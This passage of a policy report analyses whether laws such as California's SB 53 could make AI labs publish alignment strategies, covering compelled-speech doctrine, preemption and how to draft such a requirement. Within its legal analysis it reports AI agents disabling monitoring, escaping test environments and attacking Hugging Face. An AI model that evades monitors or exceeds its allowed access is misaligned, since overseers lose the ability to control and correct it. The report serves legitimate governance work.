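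A lab might reasonably argue that its SB 53 framework already is an alignment strategy. The framework must address catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading control. The law covers risks from developing a model as well as from releasing it. The framework's thresholds can describe abilities that no current model has, and the lab must explain what mitigations it would apply. A thorough lab could address all of this by explaining how it trains models to have the right goals.

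SB 53 does not require a lab to publish plans for models it hasn't trained yet. The framework has to apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with enough computing power. Mitigations are to be "based on the results of assessments", which test whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A lab can't run those assessments on a model that doesn't exist. New York's law uses the same words. Both laws require a lab to explain how it handles the models it has or is about to release, and what it would do if tests showed that one of them was dangerous.

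(The word "align" does appear twice in SB 53, but the first time it refers to incentives and the second time to legal definitions.)

A framework that met only SB 53's requirements would pass two of the five test questions, since it would state the company's position and be public and current. It might pass the question on future systems if the lab chose to set thresholds above its current models' abilities. It would probably fail the one on methods, because a lab could describe tests and access controls without explaining how it trains a model to have the right goals. It would also fail the question on what would show that the alignment approach was not working, because the law doesn't require labs to say. OpenAI's 2025 framework and Meta's current one fail the same two questions.

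The EU's Code goes further on both, because a signatory must consider tiers it hasn't reached and state when its safety argument would no longer hold. But the Code still requires safeguards against a list of risks, so a lab could comply by promising stronger monitoring at the next tier, without explaining how it would align a system its monitors could no longer understand.

SB 53 affects strategies that labs publish voluntarily. It bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The ban could cover an essay like Pachocki's, because it isn't limited to documents that the law requires. If OpenAI said that it never rewards a model's written reasoning and knew this was false, the attorney general could have a case. Predictions and plans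 are much safer for a lab, because it is hard to prove that a company never meant to do what it said. Claims about models that nobody has trained yet may fall outside the ban.

The penalties may even discourage labs from putting a strategy in their frameworks. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can owe up to $1 million, so anything in the framework becomes an enforceable promise, which it would not be in a blog post. A cautious lawyer would tell the lab to keep the framework short and put its alignment plans elsewhere.

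### A worked example

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The two stages count together, and their total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ passes the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York, so the company is a frontier developer in both states. It has no parent company and releases the model in both states and the EU in January 2027. Its duties then depend on its 2026 revenue.

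| Duty | Revenue of $400 million | Revenue of $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (both states) | No | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about the model at release (both states) | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments at release (both states) | No | Yes |
| Send the states confidential summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | The same |
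| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk (both states) | Yes | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement in New York | No | Yes |
| Give the EU's AI Office a framework and a model report | Yes, if it signed the Code | Yes, if it signed the Code |
| Publish an alignment strategy | No | No |

The main penalty clauses in both states mention only *large* frontier developers. If the smaller company, with $400 million in revenue, failed to report an incident, it would break the law, but neither clause would let the attorney general fine it. California might still be able to use its general law against unfair business practices.

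If the company used its model only internally, neither state would require it to publish a release report, whatever its revenue. With $600 million in revenue, it would still need a framework and have to send the confidential summaries. With $400 million, it would have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements, but little else. A lab could therefore train a very capable system and use it to build the next one without having to publish a document about either.

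### What labs have published to comply

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers sabotage by AI and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It is separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company said would remain voluntary. Anthropic's roadmap belongs to the voluntary policy, so SB 53 probably did not require the company to justify retiring the roadmap's alignment goal, though it did explain the decision.

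Meta's position is less clear. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish any material change to its framework and "a justification for that modification". Meta's removal of "Stop" in April 2026 was clearly material, and the Future of Life Institute reported no reason for it. Meta may have published one that the institute missed, or it may use another document to comply with the law. An official in California could ask Meta which document it treats as its legal framework and where the justification is. California should ask every large lab which document it treats as its framework, because the state can enforce only that document.

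### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation that a lab had broken SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against a misaligned model as well as against malicious users.

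OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgment that this model lacked that autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". No penalty appears to have followed.

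The dispute shows how much enforcement depends on the lab's own wording. The state would have had to prove what OpenAI's framework meant before it could prove that OpenAI had broken it. Any ambiguity would have helped the company, so a lab that writes clearly is easier to sue. OpenAI's reading also relied on a test of autonomy that it admitted was indirect. Five months later, agents running on other OpenAI models attacked another company for about two and a half days. The attack suggests that a rule that depended on detecting long-range autonomy needed a better test, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

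### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

SB 53 did not cover that attack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both, thinks the narrower coverage was a mistake.

Developers have to report "critical safety incidents", but the definition leaves a gap. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which by definition involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack doesn't appear to have come near either.

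An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds much closer to the definition, although disabling a monitor isn't necessarily deception and people could disagree about whether the risk had increased. If OpenAI did report it to the state, the report is exempt from public records requests.

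California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September. His office served a subpoena on 30 September and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

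California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law bans unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still form part of such a case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Breaking them would violate SB 53 if they were part of its published framework.

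The older laws probably suited Bonta better because SB 53's main remedy is a fine. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he is using the older laws to ask a court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and make each defendant pay $2,500 per violation. Private groups can also use the unfair competition law, as four nonprofits do against five AI companies in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

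OpenAI answered that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. In August it had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. Bonta presents the difference as evidence that OpenAI misled the public. The court has not ruled on that, and OpenAI may have had reasons for leaving some incidents out. Few of the more than 80 incidents are likely to have met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so OpenAI may have had no duty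 under that law to report most of them to anyone, and the total became public because Bonta's office investigated.

Public information about SB 53 should improve slightly in 2027. From 1 January, the Office of Emergency Services must report yearly on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must report yearly on what whistleblowers have disclosed. Both reports will go to the legislature and the governor, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so readers may not learn which labs had incidents or whether any incident involved a misaligned model. In the EU, the Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August, so it has had little time to bring a case.

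## Whether governments could require more

Congress or a US state could probably make labs publish the factual parts of an alignment strategy, such as how much computing power they use for alignment or the results of their monitoring tests. Forecasts and opinions would be much harder to require, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to force people to speak. The EU and the UK face fewer legal obstacles, so the main difficulty there is political. Political will is also limited in the United States, where none of the best-known proposals would clearly require a lab to publish an alignment strategy.

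### How American courts judge compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the speech of companies as well as people, and a law that makes a company publish information about its products regulates that speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three standards courts use to judge such laws.

| Standard | Speech it covers | What the government must show | Usual result |
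|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most speech whose content the government dictates | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law falls |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Uncertain |
| Lenient review, from *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The law is reasonably related to a government interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

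The outcome usually depends on which standard the judge picks, and a judge gets there in about three steps:

1. Decide whether the law regulates speech or conduct. A rule that labs must test their models regulates conduct, and a court may ask only whether such a rule is rational. The Congressional Research Service warns that the two can be hard to tell apart, and that the Supreme Court has not often saved a law this way. A duty to publish is almost certainly about speech.
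2. Decide whether the speech is commercial. Advertising is the clearest example. Courts have also included product warnings and some other business disclosures, but they disagree about how far the category extends. If the speech isn't commercial, strict scrutiny applies.
3. If the speech is commercial, decide whether it is purely factual and uncontroversial. If it is, the lenient test may apply. If not, the law faces intermediate scrutiny.

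The lenient test comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer named Zauderer. He advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Some businesses and a minority of judges think the test should apply only to rules that correct misleading advertising. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which opposes broad disclosure rules, complained that courts across the country had applied the test far beyond the facts of the original case.

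The test became harder to meet after the Supreme Court's decision in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (NIFLA, 2018). California had ordered licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Court refused to apply the lenient test because the notice was about the state's services, not the clinic's own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. It found that a second notice, for unlicensed centres, failed even under the lenient test because California had shown only a hypothetical problem for it to solve.

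In NIFLA, the Supreme Court did not explain what makes a fact controversial. Shiffrin argues in *Compelled Speech and the Irrelevance of Controversy* that this "injected chaos" into the law. Courts have since treated scientific disagreement as controversy in some cases, including one about cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate. Experts disagree at least as much about whether superintelligence would escape human control, so courts would probably not apply lenient review to a law requiring labs to print a warning about that risk.

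### The Ninth Circuit's recent cases

The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Its rulings matter most here because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California.

A 2022 California law required social media companies to report to the attorney general on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that these reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. The court accepted that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but said that its "opinions about and reasons for" them were different. It gave little weight to the fact that a company with no policy on hate speech could say so. It also rejected the argument that speech is commercial whenever it might interest customers,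 because that would let a state make a company reveal its managers' political affiliations.

The court did not decide whether California could require the companies to describe how they enforced their rules in general, without reference to the contested categories. California settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions the court had criticised.

The newest ruling is about climate change. SB 253, a California law passed in 2023, makes large companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261, passed the same year, makes them report the financial risks they face from climate change. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged both. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled on 9 November 2026, as WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains:

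- Companies must report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court treated these reports as commercial speech because they are factual, concern the company's own operations and matter to investors. It applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether the lenient test could apply.
- California probably cannot make companies report emissions from their suppliers and customers, because these are too remote from the company's own business.
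- California probably cannot require the climate-risk reports at all.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning on climate risk reports is the most worrying for anyone who wants to require alignment strategies. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that SB 261 required companies to predict uncertain events, such as future legislation and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their plans. The court held that this compelled companies to make subjective judgments on a politically contested subject, within a framework set by the state.

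The preliminary ruling decides which parts of the laws California can enforce while the case continues, and the trial court has yet to rule on the merits, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). That court must also decide whether the rule on suppliers' emissions can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, all of SB 253 could be struck down. The business groups or the state could seek review by a larger panel or the Supreme Court.

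The case closest to AI safety is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help the public compare models, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its First Amendment claim.

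xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse his decision, and the court had published no ruling by 28 November, as Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). California argues that the law covers "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). xAI wants strict scrutiny. If the court agreed in broad terms, the decision could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, a similar Illinois law, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Lawyers and campaigners on California's side told Transformer that they thought this unlikely. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries.

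### Applying the cases to an alignment strategy

No court has ruled on a requirement to publish an alignment strategy. Because a strategy contains several kinds of statement, a court would probably judge each kind separately. The assessments below are inferences from the Ninth Circuit's cases.

| What a law might ask for | Kind of statement | Closest ruling | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
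| Computing power and staff devoted to alignment | Fact about the lab | A company's own emissions | Good |
| Whether the lab rewards a model's written reasoning in training | Fact about the product | Own emissions, training data | Good |
| Results of tests for misalignment | Fact, if the lab has run the tests | Own emissions | Good |
| What the lab has decided to do if its monitoring stops working | Existing policy | The remark on existing policies in *X Corp.* | Fair |
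| Why the lab thinks its methods will work | Reasons and assumptions | "Reasons for" policies in *X Corp.* | Doubtful |
| When the lab expects to build AI more capable than people | Forecast | Climate-risk reports | Poor |
| How likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe | Forecast and opinion | Climate-risk reports | Poor |

A government's best argument is that an alignment strategy describes how a company makes its own product. Customers, investors and the public can use it to compare labs. A similar point about training data persuaded Judge Bernal. The lab would choose its own words, and could comply by saying it has no method for aligning superintelligence. Several labs publish such material voluntarily and promote themselves as safe, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Public companies already have to describe the main risks to their business when they sell shares,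 and those descriptions include many judgments about the future.

A lab would answer that the government would be requiring it to state opinions. Experts disagree about whether alignment is hard, whether superintelligence is close and whether AI systems can be trusted to align their successors. These disputes are now political too, since some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence. A lab whose leaders think loss of control is far-fetched would have to discuss it as a serious prospect, in categories the government chose. A lab could also cite a 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling on another California law, which required online services to report the risks their products posed to children. The court blocked that requirement because it made businesses "opine on" the risk of harmful content, even though the risk came from their own products.

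After November's ruling, the lab has the better argument against having to publish forecasts, at least in the Ninth Circuit, while the government has the better argument for requiring facts. It is hardest to predict how a court would treat assumptions, because a statement such as "our monitoring works only if training never rewards the model's reasoning" both explains a policy and describes how a product works. A court might well allow a requirement to publish that statement but reject a requirement to publish the lab's view of how long monitoring will keep working.

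Measured against the five test questions, a law limited to facts and existing policies could still require labs to name their alignment methods and say what they have decided to do if those methods fail. It would reveal less about how labs plan to handle systems more capable than today's, because many labs have forecasts and hopes about those systems but few settled policies.

SB 53 has some of the same weaknesses, because its summaries of catastrophic risk assessments require judgment about uncertain dangers, as the climate-risk reports did. The summaries are easier to defend because they concern physical harm from the lab's own models and are based on tests the lab has run. But requiring forecasts about superintelligence as well would make the law harder to defend.

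Evidence will matter as well as wording. The Ninth Circuit credited studies finding that companies cut emissions by about 7% to 8% when they had to report them. It rejected California's separate claim that the climate laws prevented misleading speech, because the state hadn't shown that companies routinely misled people. No comparable studies show that publishing alignment strategies makes AI safer. A legislature would need to collect the available evidence before passing a law, perhaps starting with cases where outsiders found a flaw in a lab's published methods and the lab fixed it. It would also help if Bonta proves that OpenAI misled the public about its incidents.

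A requirement could survive strict scrutiny, since preventing a catastrophe is about as compelling as a government interest can be. But the government would also have to show that no less restrictive measure would work, and a lab could propose giving its strategy to a regulator in confidence instead of publishing it. The Ninth Circuit suggested that California had less restrictive options on climate, such as encouraging voluntary disclosures or regulating emissions directly.

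New York may be able to require more than California can. It is in a different federal circuit, whose judges don't have to follow Ninth Circuit rulings, and the state's new AI office might be able to add publication requirements. A lab could still sue there, and the Supreme Court could settle the question for the whole country.

### Trade secrets and vagueness

Labs can also argue that requiring publication would take their property. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

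Such a claim depends on what the law makes a company reveal and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep it secret. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, before the law existed, which helps xAI. But if the state accepts general summaries like those from OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI will struggle to show that it would have to reveal anything valuable.

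The same reasoning suggests that requiring labs to disclose an alignment strategy would raise fewer problems than requiring them to disclose training data. A lab's detailed method for training a model may be a valuable secret, but its target for monitorability, or its decision to stop scaling if monitorability falls below that target, would help a competitor much less. A law that covered only future strategies would also give labs notice, and redactions like those SB 53 allows would protect most of the remaining secrets. Sokhansanj calls such redactions a "safety valve", though they also reduce transparency.

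A disclosure law could also be challenged as vague. The Constitution requires a law to give people fair notice of what they have to do, and xAI says AB 2013 fails to do this because it doesn't specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. A law that required labs to publish "an alignment strategy" without defining the term would invite the same complaint. Legislators can fix this by listing what labs must disclose, but in *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit objected that the state had made companies describe their practices in language it prescribed. Requiring a list of facts should satisfy both concerns better than requiring every lab to discuss a list of contested risks.

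### Whether Washington could block the states

Preemption means the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress could preempt a state's requirement even if the requirement was perfectly constitutional.

The most developed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *US Federal*, 2026). "Development" covers everything a developer does before deploying a model, which includes nearly all alignment work. The act would almost certainly displace a state law requiring an alignment strategy, and could also displace the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Laws of general application would survive, so California could probably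 continue its suit against OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 is much weaker, because a president cannot cancel a valid state law by order. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The order threatened some states' broadband funding and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state rules. The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act, according to AI Law Wiki's *News May 07 2026* (2026).

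A state that required alignment strategies might therefore face both a lab and the federal government in court. But the order gives neither a new constitutional argument. If the administration persuaded the courts that the First Amendment forbids requiring such disclosures, the ruling would also bind Congress and could undermine the Great American AI Act's provisions on published frameworks.

### Europe and Britain

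The EU has no equivalent of American compelled-speech doctrine. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and the freedom to run a business, but allows proportionate limits on both in the public interest. A requirement to publish an alignment strategy, with redactions for trade secrets and security, would have a good chance of meeting that standard.

The EU would mostly need to make public more of what labs already tell the AI Office under the Code of Practice. It could negotiate a stricter Code, but companies could refuse to sign it. Amending the AI Act would bind them all but take longer. A single member state probably couldn't act alone, because the Act is meant to set the same rules for AI models across the EU.

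The political trend is toward requiring less. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the EU has agreed to cut back the AI Act, that enforcement depends on a team of 36 people, and that the US government is pressing for softer rules. Published strategies might be useful to an AI Office with so few staff, because outside researchers could help check them.

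Britain has even fewer legal obstacles. Its courts can declare that an act of Parliament conflicts with the right to free expression, but they cannot strike the act down. Parliament could require a strategy from any lab that offers its models in the UK, including Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it has been slow to produce any. One reason for caution is that American labs might delay releasing models in Britain, which is a smaller market than the EU.

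Officials in the United States would benefit if the EU or the UK required labs to publish their alignment strategies. Officials in California, for example, could read the same documents, and the First Amendment does not restrict what foreign governments require.

### What is on the table in the United States

| Proposal | Status | Closest requirement | Would it make labs publish an alignment strategy? |
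|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | A public framework on catastrophic risk, with outside audits | No, though auditors could ask about one |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Introduced in the House | Information about training data and how developers train models | No |
| Utah's HB 286 | Stalled in 2026 | A public safety plan | Not explicitly |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Safety teams, outside auditors and standards for internal controls | No, unless the standards add it |
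| OpenAI's request to Congress | Published September 2026 | Alignment tests before release | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | No |

The Great American AI Act would add the most to existing law. Large developers would have to publish a framework much like the one California requires, and federally licensed auditors would assess twice a year whether it was adequate. An auditor who thought a lab had no credible way of aligning its next model could tell the federal government. Auditors would have to refer cases of imminent catastrophic risk to prosecutors. But the audit reports would go to a federal official, so the public might learn little from them.

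The draft's framework and audit requirements would expire after three years. So would its limit on state laws, unless Congress renewed it. States would therefore give up their own rules in exchange for federal ones that might not last. The draft had supporters from both parties, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the Federal Trade Commission decide what developers must disclose about their data and training. Depending on how the commission used that power, labs might have to describe some of their alignment methods, but not their assumptions or what they would do if the methods failed.

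Utah's HB 286 shows how hard it can be for a state to act. The bill would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for public safety and child protection. Its sponsor was a Republican in a strongly Republican state, but the White House still told legislators in February 2026 that it opposed the bill.

The White House Accord could produce results sooner than any bill. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These could include a requirement that each company write an alignment strategy, and the First Amendment would be little obstacle if the companies' agreement were truly voluntary. Nothing announced so far includes such a requirement, and an internal document would not help the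 public unless the companies also agreed to publish it. Anyone who wants the requirement included has less than two months to persuade the task force.

In September, OpenAI itself asked Congress to require monitoring for misalignment, written notice when a model gets around security controls, and alignment evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. It wanted Congress to act before adjourning. These rules would show how a model did on tests, but a lab could comply without explaining how it would align later models. However, the government would have to decide what counts as a pass, which OpenAI has not done for monitorability in its own strategy.

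The Next Web was sceptical of OpenAI's motives. It observed that leading labs already do everything on the list, so the rules would cost them little, while smaller competitors might need a new department. It also noted that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally backs Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI rules. Alignment evaluations would be useful even if OpenAI benefited from them, but legislators should ask whether OpenAI would support rules it doesn't already meet, such as a requirement to publish a numerical limit.

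Anthropic has a longer record of asking for compulsory publication. In July 2025 it proposed requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, which would not amount to a strategy. Its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 sets out what it wants from policymakers. An official could ask whether Anthropic would support a law requiring alignment goals with target dates, like those it has removed from its own roadmap.

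A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A lab barred from building superintelligence has less need to explain how it would align such a system. A published strategy could still matter if Congress later considered lifting the ban.

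### The case against a mandate

The best argument against requiring a strategy is that nobody knows what a good one looks like. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI rules are often poorly matched to the harm they are meant to prevent, and that regulators lack agreed technical standards. It compares fears about AI and bioweapons to the 2010 alarm over synthetic biology, whose predicted disasters did not happen. It also warns that disclosure rules can be ineffective or burden some companies more than others.

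Alignment lacks settled methods of measurement, so a regulator could check that a strategy had all the required headings but not whether it would work. Labs would have lawyers draft the strategies, and the lawyers would remove admissions that might be used in a lawsuit. Pachocki's essay is valuable largely because he admits that OpenAI's main monitoring method is getting weaker, and a compulsory version might have left that out. Labs might also keep using a published method after better ones appeared, because changing it would require a public explanation.

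This objection is serious when applied to asking for essays, but less persuasive against asking for facts, because lawyers have little room to be vague when giving a figure for computing power or a yes-or-no answer about training. The comparison with synthetic biology has also become weaker in one respect, since AI agents have now broken into other companies' systems without being asked.

### The case that disclosure is too weak

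Other critics think a mandate would achieve too little. A lab could publish a frank account of a hopeless strategy and carry on. Pachocki's September warning about scaling at full speed was about as alarming as any disclosure a law could produce, and it didn't oblige OpenAI or anyone else to do anything. Disclosure works best when readers can respond, as customers do when they avoid an unsafe car. But avoiding a lab's products wouldn't protect anyone if the lab lost control of a superintelligence. A weak law could even do harm if it led politicians to feel they had dealt with the problem.

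Many supporters of transparency laws accept part of this. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California against xAI, told Transformer that transparency is "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling". Published strategies would show legislators what each lab thinks it can promise, which would give them a basis for stronger rules. But developing rules this way takes time, and critics who expect superintelligence within a few years doubt there is enough.

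A law that required labs to pass safety tests, or to stop training above some limit, would be easier to defend in court because it would mainly regulate conduct, which the First Amendment protects much less than speech. But it would be far more expensive for the labs and harder to get through Congress. A legislature might therefore find that the mildest requirement, that a lab explain publicly how it hopes to stay in control of its AI, is the easiest to pass but the hardest to defend in court.

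## How to write a requirement

The more heavily a law punishes a lab for departing from its published alignment strategy, the less the lab will put in the strategy. This problem affects nearly every decision in drafting the law, from which document it covers to how large the fine is.

### Which document to demand

A development framework would probably be the easiest document for a legislature to require, because a leading lab has proposed requiring one. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, from July 2025, would make large developers write a "Secure Development Framework" before they release a model. Developers would describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including serious harm from a model that acts on its own against its developer's intentions. Each company would name a responsible officer, publish the framework and certify that it had complied.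 But a lab could do all this without explaining how it trains a model to have the right goals. California's SB 53 also already requires a very similar document.

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt would ask labs for a risk report rather than a safety case, in which a developer argues that a particular system is safe enough. He doesn't expect labs to write safety cases that hold up against the risks he most worries about. He also thinks the attempt would distort researchers' judgment, because they would be looking for reasons why a model is safe. A lab very likely wouldn't stop if the argument failed, so its staff would feel pressure to make a weak argument look good.

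Greenblatt's proposed report would collect the evidence for and against danger. It would cover misbehaviour by models, security incidents, whether the lab kept its own commitments, what the relevant employees think, and where there is too little evidence to rule out a risk. The lab wouldn't have to estimate the overall risk, but the report should give readers all the significant information the lab has.

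Greenblatt himself raises an objection about the burden of proof. Because evidence will be sparse and the labs control most of it, a report that finds no compelling sign of danger sounds like permission to go ahead, while a failed safety case sounds like a reason to stop. He agrees that developers should have to show their systems are safe, but doubts that news of a poor safety case would prompt strong action.

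Safety engineers have a different complaint, which is that AI researchers write the safety case after the model is finished. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that in older industries a safety case is supposed to be developed alongside the system from the start, and that its whole purpose is to collect evidence of risk. On their account, the fault Greenblatt has found is in how AI researchers use safety cases.

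Lawmakers can learn from both sides when they write a law on alignment strategies. If the law requires a lab to explain why its approach will work, the lab will respond with the advocacy that Greenblatt fears. Requiring the lab to state what it measures and which result would count as failure leaves less room for advocacy. If the lab must also admit when it has no answer, the burden of proof stays on the lab, because nobody would read "we have not decided how much monitorability is enough" as permission to go ahead.

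The most ambitious option is to open up the research itself. The AI Futures Project proposes this in AI 2040, a plan for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. The project considered four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who would see a lab's research | Share of new algorithms likely to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everyone, almost at once | 67% |
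| Filtered transparency | Auditors inside a secure site, with redacted reports for others | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on site and can't send information out | 14% |
| A ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, because there would be none | None |

The percentages are very rough guesses, and the project would like security experts to make better ones. Labs would still have to protect their model weights under any of the first three arrangements. The project prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects that use leaked algorithms. With total transparency, outside scientists could look for flaws in a lab's safety arguments, and companies would have less reason to race for an algorithm that competitors would see immediately.

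Current practice is far from this, according to a METR employee writing on Planned Obsolescence. Lawyers and communications staff at the labs reviewed the answers to METR's questions, and for months only a small group at METR could see everything. A friend of the employee compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door.

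No single government could sensibly require total transparency. It would destroy much of the labs' intellectual property, which raises the constitutional problem of taking trade secrets. A country that acted alone would also expose its labs' algorithms without getting the agreement with China that is supposed to make the exposure tolerable. And even under milder laws, a lab that must publish every embarrassing result may stop running the tests that produce them.

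A short forward-looking strategy is still the best choice for an official who wants to know how a lab plans to align its next models, as long as the law requires the strategy to state facts and decisions. A legislature should also require a risk report if it can, because the report would help outsiders judge whether the strategy was working. Greenblatt accepts that his full version of the report would be expensive. He is sympathetic to requiring it only once AI speeds up algorithmic progress by about 50% or could do an entry-level technical job, with pilot versions well before then.

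### Who has to publish, and what stays confidential

SB 53 defines its largest developers partly by revenue, so a lab with no products could escape the law's main duties. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes a better test, which would cover a company that develops models requiring more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending threshold would cover a well-funded lab that sells nothing. It should also satisfy the concern about unnecessary barriers for start-ups in OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, since few start-ups spend that much.

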